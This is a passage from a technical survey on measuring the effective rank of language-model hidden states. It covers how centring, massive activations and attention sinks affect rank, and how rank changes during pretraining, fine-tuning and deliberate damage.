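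An analyst can also apply the participation ratio to the rows by computing 1/Σu₁ᵢ⁴, where u₁ᵢ is the i-th entry of u₁. This gives the effective number of rows contributing to the top direction. For 256 sequences of 256 tokens, it would be about 65,536 if a shared mean produced that direction and about 256 if one huge token per sequence did.

The distinction is less sharp for the outputs of attention heads than for the residual stream. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), Kim, Shin and Park note that a sink's value vector enters many rows, scaled by each row's attention weight on the sink. The leading left singular vector can therefore follow the sink's whole column of attention weights. Centring removes only the part of the sink's contribution that is constant across rows.

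Kim and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with a billion parameters, using sixteen passages of 512 tokens. Even after they centred and standardised each coordinate, the leading direction over tokens was often aligned with the sinks' attention columns. The model has a gate that multiplies each head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. After the gate, the alignment was much weaker and the eigenvalue entropy rank was higher.

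### A lower bound from one long row

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single long row forces up the top singular value. Let x₀ be the long row, M = ‖x₀‖² its energy, and R the energy of all the other rows together. If θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀, then

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, summed over i ≠ 0,

is the fraction of the other rows' energy that lies along x₀. The theorem states that

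σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof uses the fact that σ₁² is at least ‖Xv‖² for every unit vector v. When v = x₀/‖x₀‖, x₀ contributes its full energy M to ‖Xv‖² and the other rows contribute αR, so σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

Dividing by the total energy M + R, and writing c for M/R, gives a lower bound on the top direction's share:

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + α)/(c + 1).

The stable rank is therefore at most 1/p. The argument that limited the eigenvalue entropy rank for a shared mean also works here, with p in place of s. For a matrix of exact rank r, the entropy satisfies

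H ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1).

The difference is that centring can remove a shared mean but leaves nearly all of x₀.

To see how long the row must be, take a sequence of 256 perpendicular rows, 255 of length 1 and one longer. The entropy bound is exact here because α is 0 and the other directions hold equal energy.

| Length of the long row | Its share of the energy | Eigenvalue entropy rank | Singular-value entropy rank |
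|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 28.2% | 97 | 243 |
| 30 | 77.9% | 5.8 | 199 |
| 100 | 97.5% | 1.29 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 1.004 | 5.1 |

Centring lowers each rank in the table by at most 1. The singular-value entropy rank falls much less than the eigenvalue version, but it too approaches one if the row's norm is large enough.

Real models can have several massive tokens in one sequence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that n such tokens would limit the effective rank to about n rather than 1. The limit may be lower, because Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between the massive tokens of Llama 2 7B. Additional rows in the same direction raise α and bring the effective rank closer to 1.

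### The entropy drop across models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues gave 7,500 mathematics problems to six models with 410 million to about 8 billion parameters, and measured the matrix-based entropy of the uncentred hidden states separately for each problem. At each layer they also recorded the length of the beginning-of-sequence token's hidden state and the proportion of attention heads that gave that token an average weight of at least 0.3.

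The token's length jumped, the entropy dropped and attention sinks appeared, all at nearly the same layer, which depended on the model and not on the prompt. Layer-to-layer changes in the token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the number of sink heads. Checks on code, prose and other mathematics problems gave similar results, as did single prompts in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

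Gemma 7B reaches the same state differently. All its tokens start out long, then the ordinary ones shrink while the first stays long. The theorem also applies here because the bound depends on the ratio c, not on the absolute length of the first token.

In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy almost equalled its theoretical upper bound. This confirms that the first token is enough to explain the low entropy. But it gives no information about the other tokens, because their arrangement can barely change the entropy when the upper bound is close to zero.

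Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also intervened on LLaMA3 8B by deleting the first layer's feed-forward output for the beginning-of-sequence token only. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and no attention sinks formed. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in more than one stage, and in these models the entropy drop disappeared fully only after a deletion at every stage. In some models, sinks persisted even though the entropy drop was gone.

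The size of this effect depends on the units. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the values in bits, but their figures show normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum, ln r). On that scale, for a prompt of 200 tokens, deleting the output raises the effective rank from about 1.1 to between 8 and 14. If the values were in bits, the rank would rise only from 1.01 to about 1.4. Even 14 out of 200 is low, and a shared mean could be part of the reason, since the matrices are uncentred.

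### The middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B

Wang measured how much massive activations affect each rank measure in an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B. The rows were the activations of about 31,000 tokens from 256 sequences. Wang computed each measure on the original rows and again after per-token normalisation, which rescales every row to the same length.

| Layer and rows | Top direction's share, centred | Eigenvalue entropy rank, centred | RankMe, uncentred | RankMe, centred |
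|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 of 28, original | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120.13 | 121.24 |
| Layer 14 of 28, normalised | 5.8% | 308.96 | 718.24 | 782.25 |
| Last layer, original | 13.4% | 192.90 | 770.63 | 822.50 |
| Last layer, normalised | 13.1% | 192.19 | 765.11 | 818.28 |

At layer 14, the eigenvalue entropy rank is 1.06 even though Wang subtracted the mean. Normalising the rows raises it to 309. A direction that all tokens shared equally would have survived normalisation, so the dominant direction must come from a small number of very long rows. If one token per sequence accounts for the whole direction, which holds 99.5 per cent of the energy, that token's row is roughly 150 times as long as a typical row.

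We can infer almost nothing about the directions below the first from a rank of 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. If the first direction holds 99.5 per cent of the energy and the rank is 1.06, both rounded, the eigenvalue entropy rank of the remaining energy could be anywhere from about 34 to the maximum. Wang argues that this measure cannot be used as a warning of collapse on unnormalised middle-layer states, because it is already near its minimum in a healthy model.

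RankMe, the singular-value entropy rank, keeps a usable range at layer 14, but the long rows still reduce it from 718 to 120. They also hide most of the effect of centring, which raises RankMe by 0.9 per cent before normalisation and by 8.9 per cent afterwards. Testing centring only on the original rows would therefore suggest that the shared mean hardly matters.

Normalising the rows changes little at the last layer because Wang took these states after the model's final RMSNorm, which had already given the rows similar lengths. Comparing the original middle-layer and last-layer states is therefore partly a comparison of states before and after that RMSNorm.

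### Dropping tokens, normalising rows or changing the formula

One remedy is to leave the first token out of the matrix. This preserves the lengths of all other tokens and loses little if the first token's hidden state is nearly constant. However, other tokens can become huge too. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds a second huge token at the eleventh position in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In DeepSeek-14B, two tokens from the chat template look ordinary until layer 22 and then closely follow the first token, which is several orders of magnitude longer than normal. Leaving even one such token in the matrix can ruin the measurement. In the 256-row example, a single row of length 100 reduces the eigenvalue entropy rank to 1.29.

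The same paper identifies sinks as hidden states whose cosine similarity with the first token exceeds 0.95. A cutoff on vector length would also work for effective rank, since length causes the problem. Both methods need a threshold, and both can exclude different tokens at different layers, so ranks at different layers may describe slightly different sets of tokens.

Per-token normalisation needs no threshold. In a sequence of 120 tokens, it reduces a single huge token's share of the energy from nearly all to 0.8 per cent. However, it discards every difference in length, including those between ordinary tokens, and gives very short rows as much influence as long ones, which amplifies any noise in them. Dividing each row by its length or by its root mean square gives the same ranks, because the two differ only by the constant factor √d.

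Most current models normalise each hidden state before passing it to the next block, which is a good argument for ignoring length. But length still affects the residual stream, because a block's output is added to the unnormalised state, so the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. The effective rank computed after per-token normalisation therefore describes the directions that the next block receives rather than the stored states.

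Normalisation should come before centring. In Wang's layer-14 data, a first token 150 times as long as the others would give a 120-token mean about 1.25 times the length of an ordinary row. Subtracting that mean before normalising gives every ordinary row a large component pointing away from the first token. If the ordinary rows were originally perpendicular to the first token, about 60 per cent of each one's energy would then lie along that direction, and normalising afterwards would preserve this artificial similarity. Anyone who drops the long tokens should also do so before computing the mean.

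The last option is to keep all the data and use a measure that gives less weight to the top direction. RankMe does this, but its value still depends on the length of the huge tokens. In the 256-row example, making the long row ten times longer reduces RankMe from 97 to 5, even though the other 255 rows stay the same. A fall in RankMe between two layers or two models could therefore reflect longer sink tokens rather than less variety among the other tokens.

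Normalising a row scales all its coordinates equally, so the few large coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found stay large relative to the others. Standardising each column, as Kim and colleagues do for attention outputs, would reduce them. Wang rejects this step for hidden states because it also removes real differences in variance between coordinates.

### Whether the middle layers compress information

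Researchers call the fall in matrix-based entropy in the middle layers a "compression valley". Skean and colleagues explained it as an information bottleneck, in which the model discards irrelevant detail. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the fall to massive activations. In their theory, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers still compress it, and late layers refine it for predicting the next token.

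Their best evidence for distinct stages comes from attention and task performance, not rank. Attention is spread over many tokens in the early layers and becomes much more concentrated once massive activations appear, which suggests that tokens exchange less information. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states work best at 25 to 75 per cent of the model's depth, while next-token prediction keeps improving up to the last layer.

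None of this shows that ordinary tokens occupy fewer directions. The entropy would fall just as far if those tokens stayed the same and one row became long enough. The good performance of middle-layer classifiers is easier to explain if ordinary tokens remain varied. If the dominant vector is nearly constant, as Chen and colleagues found, then the direction with most of the energy isn't a compressed summary of the text.

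Wang's normalised results support the same conclusion. When all tokens have equal weight, the eigenvalue entropy rank is higher at the middle layer (309) than at the last (192), whereas a valley would make it lower. Centred RankMe shows very little compression, at 782 in the middle layer and 818 in the last. These results cover only two layers of one small model, but they are more informative about ordinary tokens than an entropy that depends almost entirely on the first token.

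Some evidence suggests that the spectrum also changes in ways one huge token doesn't explain. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) tried to predict whether a sink would form at the next layer, comparing different prompts at the same layer of the same model. Adding summaries of the centred spectrum, including its effective rank, to measurements of current attention raised average precision, a score for ranking predictions, from 0.857 to 0.913. Simple measures of extreme activations did not account for this gain. In Qwen3, 10 prompts formed sinks at layer 3 and 40 formed them at layer 7, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups.

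Yang and Song also changed the singular values directly while keeping the mean and the total centred energy fixed. This weakened attention sinks in later layers of Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. So the arrangement of hidden states does change before sinks form, and that change affects the sinks. But these results concern the layers before the sink, and they don't show that ordinary tokens are compressed in the many layers after it.

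How researchers explain a low effective rank affects how they judge new architectures. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained language models whose middle layers are narrower than their early and late ones. At 2 billion parameters, the new design had a loss of 2.726, against 2.751 for a standard transformer. The standard model's normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers, while the new design's stayed higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that the standard model's token representations collapse into a low-rank subspace and that the new design prevents this.

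Their entropy formula uses the uncentred matrix, and they don't mention dropping tokens or normalising rows. The same curves could therefore arise if the new design merely reduced the first token's norm relative to the others. Their claim about collapse depends on ruling this out, but the lower loss and their finding that the new design uses its feed-forward coordinates more evenly do not. Recomputing the entropy on normalised rows would test the claim.

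## Rank as a measure of training progress and damage

Researchers often compare effective ranks across training or between layers, using the same formula throughout, instead of interpreting a single value. Keeping the formula and centring the same removes their effect from the comparison only if the mean share and the relative lengths of the rows stay roughly constant, and training can change both.

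### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They used checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For each checkpoint, they built a matrix with 15,000 rows, where each row was the last layer's hidden state for the final token of a web-text sequence of up to 512 tokens.

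Li and colleagues call their measure RankMe, but their formula uses eigenvalues, so it gives the eigenvalue entropy rank. They assume centred features, but don't report subtracting the mean or normalising each token. They do use only final tokens, which excludes the first token, the usual source of massive activations.

The rank fell sharply while the learning rate was still increasing to its full value, then rose two- to threefold, and later fell again. Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". Training loss fell almost steadily throughout. The same three phases appeared across intermediate layers, text datasets and sample sizes, although the larger OLMo-2 model may have begun another cycle of expansion and compression late in training.

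The phases coincided with changes in the models' behaviour. After 1,000 steps, the larger OLMo-2 model mostly repeated words and phrases. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly agreed with those of an n-gram model, which looks up the longest matching run of preceding tokens in the training data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching run was at most four tokens long in 72 per cent of cases. The agreement peaked late in the expansion, and most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came afterwards, as the rank fell. Li and colleagues infer that the models first memorise short phrases and then learn to use longer contexts.

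Li and colleagues' statistical evidence for a link between rank and ability is weaker than it looks. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had a correlation with rank between −0.62 and −0.89, depending on the model. But accuracy improves throughout training, so anything that declines for much of training will correlate negatively with it. The very small p-values were also calculated as if neighbouring checkpoints of one run were independent observations. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

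In another of their experiments, removing the ten largest singular directions left Pythia-1B's SciQ accuracy almost unchanged, moving it from 0.838 to 0.849. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers. The eigenvalue entropy rank depends heavily on the largest directions, so it may mostly reflect changes in directions that this task hardly needs.

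Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that they could analyse mathematically. Its singular values grow at a rate proportional to their current size, so the gaps between them widen. The model first separates the common classes, which expands the representation. It has fewer dimensions than classes, so it later fits the rare classes by reusing existing directions, and the dominant direction grows fastest. When all classes were equally common, or the model had enough dimensions, the rank rose and then levelled off. This shows that ordinary training can produce the three phases, but not that it does so for the same reason in a transformer.

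### Whether a changing mean could produce the phases

If the features were not centred, a change in the mean share could account for much of the pattern. For example, if the centred eigenvalue entropy rank stays at 200 and the mean is perpendicular to the variation, the rule R = exp(h(s)) · R₀^(1−s) gives an uncentred rank that rises from 47 to 114 as the mean share falls from 0.4 to 0.2. That 2.4-fold expansion is within the range that Li and colleagues report, although the variation around the mean has not changed.

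Song, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They use the tokens of one long document as rows, drop the first few tokens and any others with unusually long hidden states, subtract the document's own mean and compute the participation ratio of the covariance matrix. Their definition does not rescale the remaining rows. Across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, they found changes in this measure that resemble the published fall and recovery in effective rank.

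A changing mean therefore can't fully explain the early collapse and expansion, though it could exaggerate their size. It could also add to the later fall, because Cao and colleagues found that the mean share generally grew as they trained their Qwen3 model.

The early collapse also appears in much smaller models. Billa (2026) trained models with 405,000 to 85 million parameters on algorithmic tasks. On modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2.0 at every model size. In the original, uncentred form of RankMe, a value of 2 could come from a mean and one equally strong direction of variation, in which case centring would reduce it to 1. Billa also found that, in 75 to 100 per cent of cases on hard tasks, the geometry of the hidden states changed before the ability appeared.

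Even if the phases are real, rank may be a poor guide to how good a model is. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* compares 108 OLMo-style models trained with controlled variations. The best models often had a high effective rank, but not on every task or in every training set-up. Batch size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, strongly affected the rank. In small models, low rank tended to accompany a late loss of performance, but some low-rank models had no such loss. None of the geometric measures reliably predicted performance on other tasks.

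### Falling rank as progress

Garrido and colleagues introduced RankMe on the assumption that a higher rank is better. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) proposes nearly the opposite for language models. It treats training as the removal of noise, and measures that removal by how much lower a trained model's rank is than an untrained model's.

Diff-eRank is the effective rank of an untrained model's hidden states minus that of the trained model's. Each matrix holds the last layer's hidden states for one sentence, with one row per token. The method subtracts the sentence's mean row, rescales each row to unit length and computes the eigenvalue entropy. It then averages the entropies over all sentences and takes the exponential to get the rank. Across OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, Diff-eRank rose from 54 to 90 on one dataset as the loss improved.

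Diff-eRank depends on the untrained model as well as the trained one. A wider network with random weights can spread the same tokens over more directions, so Diff-eRank can grow with model size even if the trained rank doesn't fall. It rose with model size only in the last layer. In the first layer, it fell from 73 to 42 between the smallest and largest models. Subtracting the mean before rescaling the rows could also distort the results for earlier layers that contain massive tokens.

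Wei and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further until it overfitted, meaning that it got better at predicting its training text but worse at predicting new text. Diff-eRank fell from 2.161 to 2.156, so the overfitted model had a slightly higher rank. The direction is interesting, but a change of 0.005 is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

### Rank after reinforcement learning

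Post-training adapts a pretrained model to follow instructions or solve particular problems. Li and colleagues used the same formula as before to measure rank through three stages of post-training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and rose again during training on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

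After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest a lower rank goes with less varied answers. The evidence comes from one model that went through the three stages in order, so it can't separate each method's effect from the effect of its place in the sequence.

A lower rank after reinforcement learning need not mean that the model has lost information. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) tests Qwen models on sequences generated by a process with a hidden state, which the model has to infer. Simple classifiers recover the model's estimate of that state from its activations. Part of this estimate doesn't affect the next token. The effective rank fell in every reinforcement-learning run, but the share of variance carrying that part rose in some runs and fell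 in others.

### Damage that raises the rank

Researchers often monitor fine-tuning by treating a falling rank as a warning, as they do for image models whose representations can collapse. Wang tested this practice by deliberately damaging Qwen3-0.6B. Every measurement used the last-layer states of the same 256 held-out sequences from Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers. Each matrix had one row per token, with all rows rescaled to the same length. Wang computed RankMe with and without centring, and computed the eigenvalue entropy rank and k95 from the covariance matrix.

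Wang trained the model in four ways for 1,000 steps, with three random seeds each. The table gives averages over the seeds.

| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Eigenvalue entropy rank, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly | 2.530 | 812.6 | 174.8 |
| Eight Dolly examples, repeated | 4.429 | 877.9 | 329.2 |
| Learning rate 15 times higher, no warm-up | 3.153 | lower than ordinary | 183.2 |
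| One type of question only | 2.586 | 816.4 | 179.4 |

Fine-tuning repeatedly on the same eight examples raised the loss by 75 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and every rank measure also rose. The eigenvalue entropy rank nearly doubled. Anyone using falling rank as a sign of damage would therefore have judged the worst model to be the healthiest. During this training, the largest centred direction's share of the variance fell from 13.1 to 9.1 per cent. The mean's share of the total energy fell from 37 to 20 per cent, with variation around the mean making up the rest.

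The high learning rate had a different effect, lowering centred RankMe by 3.6 standard deviations and k95 by 4.1, while the eigenvalue entropy rank rose slightly, within the variation between seeds. The choice of formula can therefore affect the conclusion even when all the measures use centred data. These standard deviations come from only three seeds per condition, so their exact size means little. Training on one type of question raised the loss by only 2.2 per cent, which Wang does not count as damage.

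Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the rank. The unmodified model had a centred RankMe of 818 and an eigenvalue entropy rank of 192, and both were lower after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues found that rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, but they used a larger model, measured only final tokens and possibly did not centre the data. Fine-tuning on example answers therefore has no fixed effect on rank.

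Damage can also lower the rank. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model that loses its ability to predict text after fine-tuning on time series. The effective rank of its covariance matrices on text, averaged over 28 layers, fell from about 165 to 25. If the rows kept their original lengths, part of that fall could be due to the rows for massive tokens growing longer.

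### How the mean reverses the sign

In a second set of experiments, Wang trained each seed normally for 300 steps, then trained four copies of the resulting model in different ways for another 600 steps. With the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell in all three seeds, while uncentred RankMe rose in two of them.

| Seed | Change in centred RankMe | Gap between centred and uncentred | Change in uncentred RankMe |
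|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.7 | 60.1 to 41.0 | +14.4 |
| 1 | −6.7 | 60.6 to 43.4 | +10.5 |
| 2 | −16.4 | 59.6 to 44.7 | −1.5 |

The gap between centred and uncentred RankMe explains the opposite signs. A shared mean lowers the uncentred value relative to the centred one, so a weaker mean narrows the gap and pushes the uncentred value up. In seed 0, the narrowing added 19.1 and the change in the centred spectrum subtracted 4.7, for a net rise of 14.4. In seed 2, the narrowing added only 14.9, less than the centred fall of 16.4, so the uncentred value fell.

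A moderate change in the mean is enough to produce this effect. If the mean share fell from 0.39 to 0.29 and the centred spectrum stayed the same, the gap would narrow by about 16 under the rule for a perpendicular mean. Wang's measurements support this explanation. In all three of the other 1,000-step conditions, the average cosine similarity between rows, and with it the mean share, was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

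With duplicated data, both effects raised uncentred RankMe. Centred RankMe rose by 65 to 74, and the shrinking gap between the centred and uncentred values added another 31 to 35. One copy of each seed trained instead on mathematics problems at eight times the usual learning rate. In those copies, centred RankMe rose by less than 4 and uncentred RankMe by 14 to 18, so most of the uncentred rise came from the weaker mean.

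### Rank and held-out loss as warnings

Since damage can move the rank either way, Wang built a monitor for both rises and falls. It combined centred RankMe, the eigenvalue entropy rank, k95, the average cosine similarity and a measure of how unequal the eigenvalues are. For each measure, a standard test, CUSUM, added up departures from normal until the total crossed a threshold. Wang set the thresholds on the healthy runs of two seeds and tested them on the third, then rotated the seeds.

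The rank monitor detected all nine damaged runs within 10 to 60 steps, but a simple alarm on held-out loss, set at three standard deviations above its healthy average, needed only 10 to 30. The rank monitor was earlier in one run, by a single ten-step measurement interval. It tied in two runs and was later in the other six, by up to 50 steps. Rank has no advantage here in avoiding labelled data, because held-out loss uses the next token in the text as the correct answer.

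The monitor also raised false alarms on all three healthy test runs, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, while the loss alarm raised none. Healthy seeds differed from one another more than each one fluctuated, so two seeds were too few to show how much another might differ.

Rank helped to identify the type of damage. Centred RankMe rose with duplicated data and initially fell with the high learning rate and the mathematics problems. An alarm that detected only falls in centred RankMe never went off during the 600 steps of training on duplicated data. But an alarm doesn't necessarily mean training has failed. For the models trained on mathematics problems, loss on new problems of that kind fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98.

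All these results come from one small model and one set of held-out text. The evidence that damage can greatly raise the rank comes from a single kind of damage, though the rise appeared in every seed. Wang also used held-out loss both to define damage and as the warning signal to compare with rank, so the experiments don't test whether rank could give an early warning of declines in other abilities.

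### Attention outputs and unused dictionary features

Comparisons between parts of a model raise the same questions about centring. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), who did not run the fine-tuning experiments, compared the outputs of attention layers with those of feed-forward layers and the residual stream. Each matrix had 10 million rows, one per token. They subtracted the mean row and divided the singular-value entropy rank by the number of coordinates. They did not report rescaling the rows, but excluded any whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average.

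That exclusion should remove most massive activations. If a fraction f of the rows are huge and equally long, and the others are short, the huge rows are about √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the average length. That distance exceeds five standard deviations when the huge rows make up less than about 3.8 per cent of all rows. Somewhat shorter outliers could remain, because the longest rows inflate the standard deviation.

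Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, against about 90 per cent for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, the effective rank was 2,506 for attention outputs and 3,611 for the residual stream. But the residual stream had a lower effective rank than attention outputs in Qwen3-4B (990 against 1,122) and, on computer code, in Qwen3-8B.

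The Llama comparison would probably still hold without centring. If the attention outputs had no mean, which is the case least favourable to the finding, a mean in the residual stream would have to lower the stream's rank from 3,611 to 2,506 to close the gap. A mean perpendicular to the variation would need to make up 7.8 per cent of the sum of the singular values, which corresponds to a mean share of 0.88 to 0.96 when N = (Σcᵢ)²/Σcᵢ² is between 1,000 and 3,000. Any mean in the attention outputs would normally lower their rank too, making the gap harder to close.

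The order would be much less secure under the eigenvalue entropy rank. For example, if the centred values were 1,000 for the residual stream and 300 for attention, with mean shares of 0.5 and 0.2, the uncentred values would be 63 and 158, which reverses the order.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on the model's predictions by keeping only the largest singular directions of each kind of activation. They measured how much this reversed the increase in loss caused by deleting the activation entirely. Reversing 99 per cent of the increase took 39 per cent of the directions for attention outputs, 95 per cent for feed-forward outputs and 97 per cent for the residual stream.

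They trace the low rank partly to the output matrix, which multiplies the joined outputs of all the attention heads. The variance of the result along any direction equals the variance of the heads' outputs along a matching direction, multiplied by the amount the matrix stretches or shrinks it. The matrix further shrinks many of the weaker directions, and the singular-value entropy rank is particularly sensitive to directions with little variance.

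Low rank matters for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Some features are "dead", meaning they never become active over 10 million tokens. The next table compares dictionaries of 32,768 features, with 64 or 128 used per token.

| Llama-3.1-8B activation | Effective rank | Dead features, 64 per token | Dead features, 128 per token |
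|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention | 2,351 | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15 attention | 2,506 | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 23 attention | 2,654 | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 7.96% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Attention outputs have far more dead features in every row, but rank doesn't explain the differences within each kind of activation. Layer 23 attention has a higher rank than layer 15 attention and still has more dead features. The residual stream's ranks differ by less than 2 per cent, while its proportion of dead features at 64 per token varies more than a hundredfold.

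Wang and colleagues initialised all features within the top 768 singular directions of the centred activations. With 50 features per token, this cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. Initialising them in a random subspace made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters, not just their number. For a dictionary of a million features, the method cut the proportion of dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent, but only when combined with an optimiser that skips updates to inactive features.

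These results suggest that low rank contributes to dead features, although Wang and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. Centring probably matters little to the remedy itself, because without it the mean would take up only about one of the 768 starting directions.

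## Whether to centre: the question each rank answers

An uncentred rank estimates how many directions through the origin are needed to reconstruct the hidden states, while a centred rank estimates how many directions they vary along. Both have uses, but analysts make errors when they compute one and draw conclusions about the other.

### Linear and affine subspaces

A linear subspace consists of all combinations of a few directions, so it always contains the origin. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed vector. For example, the points (−1, 3), (0, 3) and (1, 3) lie on a horizontal line that misses the origin. One direction and a fixed offset describe them, so their affine dimension is 1. Describing them without an offset takes two directions, so their linear dimension is 2.

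The uncentred SVD finds the best linear subspace for a set of points, and the centred SVD finds the best affine one, with the mean as its offset. Write L(k) for the squared error of the best k-dimensional linear subspace and A(k) for that of the best affine one. Then

L(k + 1) ≤ A(k) ≤ L(k).

The first inequality holds because every k-dimensional affine subspace lies inside a linear subspace of dimension k + 1. The second holds because every linear subspace is an affine subspace with zero offset.

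For the same absolute error, the two counts differ by at most one. Effective ranks can differ by hundreds because they depend on relative error, and the uncentred total includes the energy of the mean. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and a mean share of 0.9, the uncentred k90 is 1. But rebuilding the hidden states from that one direction gives nearly the same vector for every input, because the missing 10 per cent of the energy contains almost all the differences between inputs. Reducing the error to 10 per cent of the variation around the mean takes 900 directions, with or without centring.

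### Distinct inputs and the number of features

Hidden states in that example are about 100 units long, and two chosen at random are about 45 units apart. Centring doesn't change the distance between them, so an uncentred rank near 1 doesn't show that the inputs have become hard to tell apart. A linear classifier computes w·x + b, and the constant b can cancel the mean's contribution, w·μ. With 1,000 directions of variation, such a classifier can reproduce any division of 1,001 randomly drawn states into two classes. A large mean does cause problems when numbers have limited precision, as in four-bit training.

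A low rank also doesn't show that a model uses few features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on embeddings with far fewer coordinates. Each input used between 32 and 128 features, depending on the type of model. Rank can't exceed the number of coordinates, so no rank measure, centred or not, could count these features. A feature that is rarely active also adds little energy, however important it is when it appears.

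Centring removes one kind of feature, the kind that is equally active for every input. Such a feature contributes only to the mean, so it does not count towards a centred rank.

### How a shared mean inflates cosine similarity

Suppose a large dataset has mean μ = (0, 3) and two of its hidden states are (1, 3) and (−1, 3). They differ from the mean in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. After subtracting μ they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a similarity of −1. The mean has to come from the larger dataset, because centring two distinct vectors on their own average always gives a similarity of −1.

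More generally, let a and b be the deviations of two hidden states from the mean. If they have equal length and are perpendicular to μ, then

cos(μ + a, μ + b) = s + (1 − s) cos(a, b), where s = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + ‖a‖²).

If every row's deviation has this length, s is the mean share. With s = 0.9, every similarity lies between 0.8 and 1, even between states that deviate from the mean in opposite directions.

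In *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance*, Anglade, Lehalle and Massy (2026) embedded short news summaries with the language model ModernBERT. Three versions of the same story about heatwaves had similarities of 0.95 to 0.99, while texts on unrelated subjects (heatwaves, the war in Ukraine and global economic growth) had similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. If the formula applies with s = 0.92, these differences of a few hundredths reflect a large contrast: the centred similarities are about 0.38 to 0.88 for the three versions and −0.13 to 0.13 for the unrelated texts.

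The formula stretches the similarity scale without changing the order, so each text would keep the same nearest neighbours. The order changes only if some states are closer to the mean than others. A state close to the mean has a fairly high uncentred similarity to almost everything, and measuring angles from the mean removes this effect.

### Results that favour centring

Bangachev and colleagues tested whether centring makes embeddings from different models more similar. They compared 30 sets of embeddings from language, text, image and combined text-and-image models, using a dataset of captioned images. For each pair of models, they measured the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest in the other. Subtracting each model's mean and rescaling the rows to unit length raised the overlap for every pair. Similarity also rose for nearly all pairs on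 other measures and on two further datasets.

This result depends on the rescaling. The original rows already had unit length, and for such rows the nearest neighbours by cosine are also the nearest by distance. Subtracting the mean leaves all distances the same, so the neighbours by distance change only when the rows are rescaled. The standard form of CKA, one of the other measures, already subtracts the mean, so any gain there must also come from rescaling.

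For the language models, some of the mean may come from massive activations. Bangachev and colleagues represented each text by the average of its middle-layer hidden states. If the first token's state is nearly constant across texts and has a hundred times the norm of the others, it dominates every text's average. Averaging then turns a spike in one row per sequence into a large component shared by all the pooled rows, which centring can remove.

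Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested centring differently, by predicting how similar a model's hidden states are for pairs of words. They used eight language models and 5,000 common nouns. Their three baseline predictors were similarities from FastText, BERT and the hidden states of the other seven models. They added two measures based on each model's own answers in word-association tasks. In one task, the model was given a cue and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the other, it produced five associations freely.

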